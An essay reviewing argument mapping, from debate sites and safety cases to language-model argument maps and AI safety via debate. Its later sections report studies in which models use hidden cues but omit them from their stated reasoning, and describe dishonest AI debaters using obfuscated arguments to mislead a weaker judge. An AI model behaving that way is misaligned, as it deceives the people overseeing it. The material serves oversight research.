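This is a good answer to the question of who benefits. The high-street map is more useful to the councillor than to the planner, who already knows what she thinks. But then the people who benefit aren't the ones who do the work, so somebody must pay for it. The Society Library stopped mapping Diablo Canyon when its grant ran out. Joyce also says that clients can get the result as a report, a decision model or a chatbot, with the map behind it as "proof of work". A councillor who receives a report has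 to trust whoever condensed the map unless she checks the map herself, and Joyce doesn't say how often clients do that.

Several of Alexander's readers defended simpler records, such as shared notes or a whiteboard. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten argued that shared notes let people leave a point without fear of losing track of it. The commenter added that notes also make it easier to concede a point, because both sides can see how much of the disagreement remains.

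Another reader warned that a longer map may persuade people less. Most people who see a long argument for a strange conclusion assume that one of the steps is wrong, even if they can't find it. This is often sensible, because if an argument needs ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. A map makes each step easier to check, but a reader who has no time to check them mainly learns that the argument has many steps.

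### Leverage's search for agreement

Leverage Research, an American nonprofit, experimented with argument mapping in the early 2010s as a way to bring people to agreement. In its 2020 report, it judged the method a failure. Harrison Durland, who would like to see mapping applied to AI policy, disputes that conclusion in *Response to Leverage's research report on "argument mapping"*.

Leverage was looking for gains of 10 to 100 times in a group's ability to reach consensus. Durland points out that even a 10% gain would be enormously valuable on an important question. Gains as large as Leverage wanted may also be impossible. If the measure were the share of disputes resolved, a group that already resolved one in five could improve fivefold at most.

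Durland also objects to how Leverage drew its maps. Leverage relied heavily on formal logic and deductive arguments, and concluded that good maps need highly skilled contributors. Durland thinks contributors needed that much skill largely because Leverage relied on formal logic and deduction. One of the test topics was whether the world needs saving. He considers that topic badly framed, and it is hard to imagine a group agreeing on it by any method.

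His most important objection is that Leverage considered only the participants and ignored the audience. Researchers who have staked their reputations on a view may never give it up, but a funder who can quickly see that they never answered an objection may stop funding them. The researchers could even become more candid to avoid looking stubborn in public. This objection adds an incentive to Joyce's argument about third parties.

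Durland doesn't regard his objections as definitive. Leverage added a note in December 2020 saying that later events had confirmed its assessment, since nothing new had succeeded. Its long list of software left out Kialo, which Durland considers one of the most successful platforms, but this objection is weaker than it looks because Kialo has grown mainly through schools, where nobody is trying to reach consensus on a disputed question.

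*Enhanced Discourse Norms* (Anders 2021), a companion study, suggests that a method could miss the bar and still be useful, even to Leverage. It describes a habit Anders's colleagues adopted for arguments that had got stuck. Instead of repeating the evidence, one person asks the other, "How did you get to that conclusion?" The answer might be "I said the first objection I could think of", which helps both of them judge how seriously to take the objection. Anders estimates that the habit improved people's ability to agree by two to five times at most. Even so, about 10 to 15 people learned to use it well, and most kept it up for years.

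Those figures are rough recollections from inside the group, and Anders kept no record of what anyone said in the first test. The failure of the compulsory version is more informative. He and a partner tried to explain the thinking behind every statement, but after a few exchanges they agreed that it was cumbersome and useless, and gave up. People kept the technique when they could use it only when stuck, but dropped it when they had to use it all the time. Most mapping tools resemble the compulsory version because they require the structure from the first box.

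### What mapping costs the person doing it

Some of the software was bad. *Debate tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes its writer's attempt to map the case for cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later. The writer started with Argunet, a free German program, but couldn't find a way to move a box once it was created. bCisive worked much better and soon produced a usable map. But the writer stopped there too, because it was pointless to continue without other people's objections and because bCisive did little with the information beyond displaying it.

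The writer also suspected that the labels, such as "evidence" or "argument against", mattered more than the boxes and would work just as well in a table. A commenter who had managed a project on diagrams for computer programs in the 1980s thought all such attempts failed because a program has too many connections to draw clearly on a flat page.

Learning to map takes time as well. The Wikipedia article *Argument map* warns that teachers may do better to spend the coaching hours on the course subject. Skilled teachers are scarce too, though Twardy, an outsider to the Melbourne method, reported gains more than three times those of other methods. Simple websites need less teaching, but the dropouts from the IARPA trials showed that even a couple of hours can be too much for people with no stake in the result.

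Authors also lose some control over presentation when they move from prose to a map. An essayist can open with her best point, hurry past her worst, and restate a familiar idea so well that readers remember it as hers. On a map, her worst point gets as large a box as her best, and a moderator may delete the restatement as a duplicate. People can also find a written record inconvenient. One of Alexander's readers at Astral Codex Ten remembers outlining an argument for some fellow students, who accepted the first step and then rejected the second on exactly opposite grounds. The reader thinks some people dislike records because records make lying harder.

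### Places where people do take part

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. When a reply succeeds, the poster awards its author a "delta", and the forum displays each user's total. Alexander calls the forum the closest thing to a success but says it is only a community of people trying to argue, without any mechanical change to the format. The forum complicates his claim that mapping apps have no natural users, because it shows that some people do want to argue carefully and in good faith, though they are content to do it in ordinary paragraphs.

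Joyce's counterexample is Wikipedia, where volunteers sort contested claims, attach sources and make the result easy to navigate, all for the benefit of third parties. Its articles carry no byline, so a project can survive the loss of personal credit. But someone can improve Wikipedia by correcting one sentence, without deciding which claim the sentence supports. Under its neutrality policy, editors also describe the positions in a dispute, so they don't have to settle it. Joyce acknowledges that Wikipedia isn't an argument map and proposes adding a layer of structured argument to something like it, but volunteers have not been drawn to that kind of work.

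Competitive debating, as a commenter on *Debate tools* describes it, has more structure and uses no special software. In American policy debate, everyone takes notes in columns, one for each speech, so that every reply sits beside the point it answers. Debaters used to do this with a four-colour pen and a legal pad, and many now use spreadsheets. They number their arguments aloud so that the judge can keep the same notes. They have a strong incentive to keep track, because a point that nobody answers counts as conceded. Some students spend 20 to 60 hours a week on debate.

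| | What draws people in | Structure of the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping courses | Teachers set the work | Full maps |
| Policy debate | A judge picks the winner | Numbered points with replies alongside |
| r/changemyview | Credit for changing someone's mind | Ordinary replies |
| Wikipedia | A huge readership | Prose with sources |

Four cases are weak evidence, but in the two with a lot of structure, the writer has to satisfy a particular reader who can mark her down. The planner on a public debate site has no such reader. Joyce comes close to saying this when she writes that people will map arguments only when forced, and that "students can be forced".

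Structure didn't make the debaters' conclusions reliable, either. The same commenter says that a team can win by making so many adequate arguments that its opponents don't have time to answer them all. The commenter once judged a round whose outcome depended on whether a policy would make aliens more likely to find and exterminate humanity.

### Safety cases

Safety engineers have drawn argument maps as part of their work since the 1990s. The maps show safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The standard format, goal structuring notation (GSN), grew out of a project at York. Researchers there first tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety arguments. But engineers needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with a method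 for breaking a system's goals into smaller ones, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*.

In GSN a claim is a "goal", a "strategy" explains how the goals below it add up to the one above, and a "solution" points to a piece of evidence. "Context" states the conditions under which the argument applies. If the council decided to close the high street with rising bollards, part of the safety case might look like this:

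- Goal: The bollards are acceptably safe in daily use.
  - Context: Buses, ambulances and permit holders may drive through.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard the council has identified.
    - Goal: A bollard will not rise beneath a vehicle.
      - Solution: Results of 500 test passes over the sensor.
    - Goal: Ambulances can get through during a power cut.
      - Solution: Record of a drill with the power off.

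An inspector can immediately see what the council is relying on and ask for the test results. If all 500 passes used cars, the sensor may not detect a motorcycle. But if nobody thought of a cyclist riding close behind a bus, the chart has no branch for that case, even though every goal on it has evidence beneath it.

Engineers took this up because regulators made them argue for safety. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* traces the change in Britain. A 1965 law required safety cases from nuclear sites. Elsewhere, regulators mostly wrote detailed rules after each kind of accident and couldn't keep up with new technology. A 1974 act instead set general goals and left employers to show how they met them. After an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry led to 1992 regulations requiring safety cases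 offshore. Britain extended the requirement to military aircraft in 2002.

By 2013, one company had licensed its safety-case software to 3,000 users, most of whom used it to draw GSN charts. The company reported that 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. European air traffic control required the notation, and engineers had used it for medical devices and for the driverless pods at Heathrow airport. York collected these figures to demonstrate the impact of its own research, so it had an incentive to pick favorable ones. Even so, GSN has kept professional users for decades, although its boxes and links are much like those that volunteers abandoned. Researchers have since proposed safety cases for the most advanced AI systems.

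Safety cases therefore count against the idea that people can't or won't work with argument diagrams. Engineers have salaries and training, and their subject is easier than the council's because a regulator has usually settled what risk is acceptable before the argument starts. But an operator also needs permission to run an oil platform, so it can't skip drawing the argument because of the effort.

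### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe low in the fuselage. The aircraft had an accepted safety case, finished the year before. The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

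Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led that inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009). Its summary, which appears in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by everyone who handled the safety case:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe, and deliberately hid the extent of the gaps from its customer.
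- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports.
- The Ministry of Defence's project team failed to read the reports carefully. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave concluded that with proper care, the safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

BAE's own reports recorded the hazard as open, so a reviewer could have found the gap and asked about it just by reading them. Unlike the Lean kernel, which can't accept a proof without checking it, QinetiQ could sign a safety case without reading it.

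Most people involved, including the reviewers, also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The split on Alexander's AI panel was similar, with one side relying on a long record of little trouble and the other on an analysis of what could go wrong. The Nimrod's record was real evidence, but it included more trouble than people supposed. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004.

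Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that none of the engineers or aircrew at the Nimrods' base had helped write the safety case and that very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

### How reviewers go wrong

York's account quotes the Nimrod Review as calling GSN a useful way to present a complex argument, but by 2017 Haddon-Cave was also warning against it. He had seen charts several yards long and thought their complexity gave people false comfort. He also objected that a chart whose top goal is "the system is safe" leads its authors to look for reasons to believe it. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who helped to develop GSN at York, recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" and pointing out where they aren't.

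Haddon-Cave summarises Kelly's own list of traps. One is a goal such as "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", supported only by a pointer to the hazard log, when the record in the log is messier. The bollard chart could easily have the same flaw. Another trap, which Kelly called the illusion of pictures, is that coloured, hyperlinked charts make both authors and readers overconfident, though the number of boxes doesn't show how good the argument is. He also observed that a safety case needs one person to build it and another to attack its assumptions, and that the second is too often missing.

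A sound chart can still fail to apply to the case at hand. The MoD's *Tornado Safety Case* (2004) sets out the safety argument for a strike aircraft as a network of goals, and its opening notes state that it focuses on peacetime operations. The RAF had flown Tornados in the invasion of Iraq less than a year earlier. A reader who skipped the notes could think the argument covered more than it did.

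A former railway inspector made similar complaints to the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. He said auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

None of this shows how often reviewers miss a serious flaw. Inquiries follow disasters, so they reveal little about sound safety cases or about the hazards that engineers fixed because they had to write one. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended keeping them, but making them shorter and writing them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would stop assuming safety. In a 2013 speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Judiciary of England and Wales), he said that the government had accepted almost all of his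 84 recommendations.

The new name didn't last, and some of the old faults returned. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, still calls them safety cases. It reports that all too often they are just stores of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim of safety.

### Attracting users and catching errors

The best explanation for the empty debate sites is that mapping takes effort from the author and mostly benefits other people. Clumsy software and long training add to the effort, but engineers put up with both when a regulator insists. Losing credit for their work probably deters some essayists, though it didn't stop people from writing Wikipedia. Alexander's point about demand holds in a narrower form than he gives it. Plenty of people want to argue, but few will map their arguments unless a reader they need to satisfy asks them to.

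Whether a map catches errors is a separate question from whether people use it. Lean would check a proof correctly even if it had only one user. The Nimrod safety case was legally required and had a large budget and an independent adviser, yet the people responsible accepted it with the fatal hazard unresolved. Alexander's point about weight also applies, because even a diligent reviewer has to judge how much weight to give 30 years of flying against the danger of a hot pipe near a fuel tank.

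The council could copy the regulators and refuse to vote on any street closure until the planner submits a map of her case. She would probably submit one, but a councillor would still have to read it and think to ask what time of year the trial took place.

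## Argument maps written by language models

Language models remove most of the labour that discourages authors from mapping arguments. They also produce a great deal of reasoning that needs checking. They usually explain an answer in prose, and they often write out their steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought. A reader has to identify the claims and work out how they connect before she can test any of them.

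Several research groups have therefore built systems in which a model writes its reasoning as a map. In some, a fixed rule computes the answer from the map, while in others the model gives the answer itself. This difference affects how much a reader can learn from the map.

### A verdict computed from a model's arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, start with a claim that is either true or false. Their system works in three steps:

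1. It prompts the model for one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. A deeper version does the same for each of those arguments, which makes seven boxes including the claim.
2. It prompts the model separately for its confidence in each argument, from 0 to 100%. These figures become the base scores.
3. It combines the scores with DF-QuAD and labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

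One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Mixtral answered "false" both when asked directly and when prompted with chain-of-thought. For the map, it gave 0.85 to a supporting argument that the works were once controversial, and 0.70 to an attacking argument about the lack of precise historical records. The claim's final score was 0.75, so the verdict was "true". Under DF-QuAD, these two arguments move the claim only 15% of the way from its base score to 1. The claim must therefore have started at about 0.71, and the arguments raised it by only about 0.04.

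The accuracy tests point the same way. Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on 500 claims from each of three collections. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for GPT-4o mini, using the three-box version of the map:

| Claims | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Confidence only, no arguments | Map, claim starts at 0.5 | Map, claim starts at model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
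| Common misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| Several-step questions | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| Medical exam questions | 74 | 72 | 71 | 62 | 71 |

Maps that start from the model's own estimate are about as accurate as chain-of-thought, but hardly more accurate than asking the model how confident it is without drawing a map. When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments affect the result, accuracy falls by seven to nine points. Han and colleagues found a similar drop with their method. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the starting score, which the map doesn't explain. These models are several generations old, and current ones may write arguments that contribute more.

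Asking a model for a number is a crude way to set a base score, but it may be hard to improve on. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) found that it outperformed considerably more complex methods.

### Contesting the verdict

A user who disagrees with the verdict can change a score or add an argument, and the rule recomputes the result. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because a fallacious argument against it had a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true".

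Freedman and colleagues proved that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening or adding an argument on the claim's side cannot lower the claim's final strength, and doing the same for the other side cannot raise it. An edit can still have no effect, for example when another attacker already has a strength of 1. The quadratic energy rule provides a stricter guarantee, under which such an edit must change the final strength. A user who argues with a chatbot in prose has neither guarantee.

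The guarantee also holds when the user is wrong. If the planner raises the base score of her claim about the shops' takings from 0.6 to 1, the score of the case for closing the high street rises from 0.76 to 0.93, regardless of what the shops earned.

ArgLLM-App, the website that Dejl and colleagues built around this method, lets anyone try it on a yes-or-no question, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. Users can add arguments on the map or in a chat, and can upload documents for the model to draw on. The site limits maps to two layers of arguments to avoid overloading people, but each argument can have up to four supporting and four attacking arguments, so the largest map would contain 73 boxes. The site can't handle open questions, such as what should happen to traffic in the high street.

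An edit on ArgLLM-App affects only the current case, so the next user may encounter the same mistake. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) propose ArgEval, a system whose corrections carry over to later cases. A model reads policy documents and builds one general map for each option, with conditions for when each argument applies. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. One argument against a treatment applies if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. A doctor's correction to that argument applies to every later patient who meets the condition, even if the correction is mistaken. In one case study, corrections prompted by a single patient's case substantially improved the system's performance.

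### Glassbox and its panel of judges

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat system that takes open-ended questions and shows a map beside each answer. The system chooses among four kinds of map. A program calculates strengths for two of them, QBAFs and Bayesian maps. The other two, Toulmin maps and propositional maps, have no numbers. Propositional maps link logical formulas by named rules of inference.

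Before Glassbox shows a map, a panel of language models votes on it. The user chooses a panel of zero to seven judges. Each judge passes or fails the map on syntax, validity, readability, contrastivity, completeness and calibration. If the map doesn't win a majority, the model that wrote it receives the judges' comments and repairs it, and the panel votes again. After one to three failed repairs, depending on the setting, Glassbox shows the last version anyway. The user can read all the votes and comments.

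In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept her fourth request this month to review a paper. Two of the three judges reject the first map because its two supporting arguments aren't connected to the claim, so only the attacks count. In the repaired map, the case for accepting scores 40%. The researcher thinks she has more time than the model assumed, so she raises the score of the argument about her time from 0.60 to 0.90, and the program immediately recalculates the result as 52%. She then submits the edit with a note. Glassbox instructs the model either to adopt a user's edits or to justify keeping its original map. The model adopts her edit and drops an attack about her other commitments, which she answered in the note. The case for accepting then scores 63%.

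The judges caught a fault in how the map was drawn, but it is less clear whether they would catch a false premise. Truth is not explicitly one of the six criteria, and Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the judges against human raters. Ajjour and colleagues tested models on five argument skills and found them worst at judging quality.

Nowak and colleagues also tested whether writing a map makes the answers worse. They used two models and three benchmarks: HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text; the multiple-choice part of HLE, a set of expert-level academic questions; and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps to answer. They switched off the judges to isolate the effect of the maps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the "Auto" column, Glassbox chose the kind of map, if any, for each question.

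| Model and benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Propositional | Toulmin | QBAF | Bayesian | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HellaSwag | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HLE | 20.2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HellaSwag | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
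| Claude Haiku 5.5, HLE | 25.6 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that maps cause no systematic loss of accuracy. This fits Claude's results, which average 0.2 points higher with a fixed type of map than with chain-of-thought, but DeepSeek's average 1.6 points lower. The largest losses are on StrategyQA, where DeepSeek scores about five points lower with Toulmin maps and QBAFs. With 682 questions, a gap that size is hard to attribute to chance alone, although one or two large gaps are less surprising among 30 comparisons. Claude's three-point gain on HLE with Bayesian maps could easily be due to chance.

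This test doesn't show whether a map exposes a wrong answer. On HLE, both models were wrong more than 70% of the time, and nearly all of those wrong answers would have come with a map. Nowak and colleagues didn't test whether maps help people find planted errors, leaving that for later work.

### GroundWork and four professionals

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is for people who argue from many documents, such as lawyers and medical researchers. A language model breaks each document into Toulmin's parts of an argument, with every part linked to its source. The user then assembles an argument from the parts on a shared workbench. The model can propose additions, but they enter the argument only if the user accepts them.

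In one scenario, an invented researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing therapy. GroundWork finds sixteen pieces of evidence for the claim and four against. When she colours them by source, she sees that twelve of the sixteen come from mouse studies. In the one large trial with patients, 27.7% responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing therapy alone. The step from mice to patients does not appear in any of the documents, so GroundWork shows it as an inferred warrant, which she can question. DF-QuAD would have counted the twelve mouse results as independent support, although they all depend on that one step.

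Vink and colleagues then demonstrated GroundWork in sessions of about an hour to four professionals, who worked in consulting, product development, law and immunology. The participants recognised the parts of an argument from their own work but assembled them in different orders. The lawyer usually starts from a claim and looks for support, while the consultant collects fragments until a picture emerges.

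A support link also leaves out much of what these professionals use to judge evidence. The lawyer said a Supreme Court ruling outweighs those of lower courts. The immunologist doesn't treat a paper as established evidence until other scientists have reviewed it, and the consultant checks whether a text and a diagram date from the same year. This is close to Alexander's objection that people mostly disagree about weight. Vink and colleagues suggest that models could gather such details and leave the weighing to the expert.

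The consultant was also reluctant to hand over the sorting of documents, calling it "my way of learning to understand those documents". A professional who receives a finished map saves time but may lose some of that understanding.

The study can't show whether GroundWork improves anyone's conclusions, because participants watched a demonstration of it rather than using it for their own work. Vink and colleagues warn that a coherent structure isn't evidence that the reasoning is sound.

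### Stated reasons and real ones

Suppose the planner asks a model whether to close the high street and mentions that her director is keen on the idea. The model might favour closure because of that remark, then write a map about takings and bus journeys. Every box could be true, but the director wouldn't appear in any of them. The map would be unfaithful, meaning that its reasons are not the ones that produced the answer.

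*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes studies in which researchers hid a cue to the answer in the question. The models often used the cue but left it out of their written reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) explains that a model's text can contain valid steps to the answer without showing the steps the model took. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about how it reached that answer.

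Explanations still carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

Cakar and Kristensson think faithfulness is the wrong thing to ask for. They argue that nobody can observe the neural processes behind a person's argument either, so we judge people by whether their arguments are sound, and we could treat models the same way. This is a good reply if the councillor can check the whole argument, since a sound case for closure is sound whatever led the model to write it. But she probably can't check everything, so she has to hope that the model looked for objections fairly. If the director's wishes biased the answer, they may also have kept the Christmas objection off the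 map. To predict what the model would recommend for the next street, she also needs to know what determines its answers.

### What an edit proves

If a user edits a reason in an argument map and the answer changes, the reason mattered to whatever computed the answer. That may not be the language model that wrote the map, so the change doesn't by itself show that the map is faithful to the model's reasoning.

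In an argumentative LLM, a rule computes the verdict using only the arguments' scores and the links between them. Dejl and colleagues call these argument maps "faithful by construction", and they are faithful as explanations of the verdict, since nothing else can have affected it. They would be equally faithful if the model had picked the scores at random. Editing a map therefore shows how the rule responds, but not why the model rated an argument at 0.9.

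When the model works out the answer itself, editing its intermediate steps may not change that answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on tasks where those steps completely determine the answer. On a fact-checking task, each model answered a list of yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gave a verdict. The verdict matched the model's own list about 72% of the time. Somov and colleagues then edited the list and asked for a new verdict. The verdict matched the list both before and after the edit only about 49% of the time. The gap largely disappeared when the models passed their lists to an external tool that computed the verdict.

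The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error, which is a problem for a user trying to fix a mistake. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Somov and colleagues found that training a model to follow edits helped substantially, so newer systems may do better.

Glassbox combines the two arrangements. In the example about the review request, the program produced the rise from 40% to 52%, and anyone who made the same edit would get the same figure. The rise to 63% came from the model's revised map. Because Glassbox had told the model to adopt the edit or defend its map, the model's reply shows that it followed the instruction, but not that the researcher's lack of time led to the original answer.

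### Finding errors with maps and with prose

An unfaithful map could still help the councillor notice that an argument is wrong. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, ran a controlled test of this with 204 people recruited online. For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave a first answer, read a model's reasoning and then gave a final answer. Some saw the reasoning as an interactive argument map, and others saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. On five of the puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

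On verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues, people with maps were 14 percentage points less likely to follow the wrong reasoning and 13 points more likely to replace it with the right answer. All of this benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. It appeared mainly among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking.

Maps made people worse at judging reasoning about visual puzzles, which involved completing a pattern of shapes. People with maps corrected wrong reasoning 23 points less often and rejected correct reasoning 19 points more often. Wang and colleagues think that describing shapes in boxes of text made them harder to check against the picture.

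People preferred the format that helped them less on both kinds of puzzle. They found the maps more satisfying than text on the visual puzzles and less satisfying on the verbal ones. If this holds elsewhere, it may be another reason mapping tools lose users, and it fits Kelly's warning that charts can make readers overconfident.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 undergraduates on solutions to school maths problems. Students who saw the calculation as an interactive graph correctly judged 85.6% of solutions, and those who read plain text 73.5%. But nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%. A better measure is how often students found the faulty step, which was 85.2% with the graph and 66.1% with text.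 The graph wasn't an argument map, though, and students who used it weren't significantly more accurate than those who used interactive versions that presented the steps as highlighted text or as code. The benefit may have come from features all three shared, such as colour-coding and a summary of the problem.

The Graphionale result is the more relevant of the two, and is evidence that a map can help an outsider catch a bad argument. But a logic puzzle contains everything the reader needs, so she can check each box against the clues. Wang and colleagues note that real decisions often involve ambiguity and conflicting values. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents another diagram tool for finding errors in model reasoning, says that its approach remains untested on less structured material such as legal argument. The councillor's problem is harder because neither format can show her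 a fact that the model left out.

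## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

A second AI system, rewarded for finding fault with the first, might tell the councillor what the first left out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a game of this kind. Two systems receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave more true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and the systems improve by playing against copies of themselves. After training, a system can answer questions without holding a debate.

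Irving and colleagues wanted a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check on their own, so the judge may know far less than the debaters.

### One path through the tree

Suppose a conclusion rests on three sub-claims, each of those rests on three more, and so on for six levels. The full map contains

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 claims

At the Society Library's rate of 1.4 hours per claim, making this map would take about 1,500 hours. In a debate, the challenger disputes one sub-claim, and the defender gives three reasons for it. The challenger then disputes one of those reasons. After six steps they reach a claim with no reasons beneath it, and the judge has to settle only that claim. If a strong challenger could attack anywhere on the map and still lost, that is evidence for the whole map.

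In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each turn could change the judge's decision, so the debate continues until one side has no reply that could change it again. The debaters leave out other considerations relevant to the choice, such as the beaches.

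In a debate, a judge can rule on a question she couldn't answer herself, such as how many primes there are below 1,000. The correct count is 168. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 169, with 95 below 500 and 74 above. Her opponent, Bob, has counted 73 in the upper half, so he disputes that half. Alice splits it again, and after about ten splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has only had to add pairs of numbers and test that one number. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect players and enough turns, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

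But Bob knew which half to dispute because he had counted the primes himself. The proof assumes that the players have unlimited computing power. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and say that only experiments can show where this holds. An honest debater has to find the flaw in a false argument, and the judge has to recognise it.

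In this game, a debater can win by exposing one flaw, whereas policy debaters have to answer every point. This rule makes sense for the game if the conclusion depends on all its sub-claims, but not if they are separate reasons, like takings and exhaust fumes. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

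"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it correctly identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The setup favoured the honest debater, because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't lie about its colour.

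### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick. One trick was to use a vague word and decide later what it meant. Their remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no record of the later debate.

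Researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which have a wrong conclusion and a flaw that neither debater can locate. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that the product of two enormous primes is itself prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them may be impractical. The debater splits the possible divisors into three ranges and says that none of them contains a factor, then splits each range into three more, and so on. After six levels there are 729 claims at the bottom of the map, and all but one are true.

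The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but does not know which range to dispute. If it chooses at random, the debate will end at a true claim 728 times out of 729, and the judge will rule for the dishonest debater. It would take about 500 debates to have an even chance of reaching the false claim. Somebody could check all 729 ranges, but a number with hundreds of digits would have far too many to check.

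The judge can't reject arguments simply for being long, because an honest debater may need a long one too. Suppose a sound argument also has 729 claims at the bottom. Every claim that anyone checks is true, but the opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. To the judge, this looks almost the same as the dishonest case. If she is 99.9% sure of each claim and her doubts are independent, she can be only 48% sure that all of them are true.

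Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could see through the example about primes by learning that finding factors is much harder than testing for primality. They had no such answer for physics, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

The debater needs a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then finds another like it and repeats the process. Eventually it is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost any answer. A physicist might sense that the argument was going wrong, but if she sensed this from years of solving problems, she might not be able to justify it to the judge.

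Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if it is small enough for debaters to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They doubt that many important decisions have arguments of either kind.

### Asking for odds instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters must write out the full argument, which loses much of the work saved by following only one path through it.

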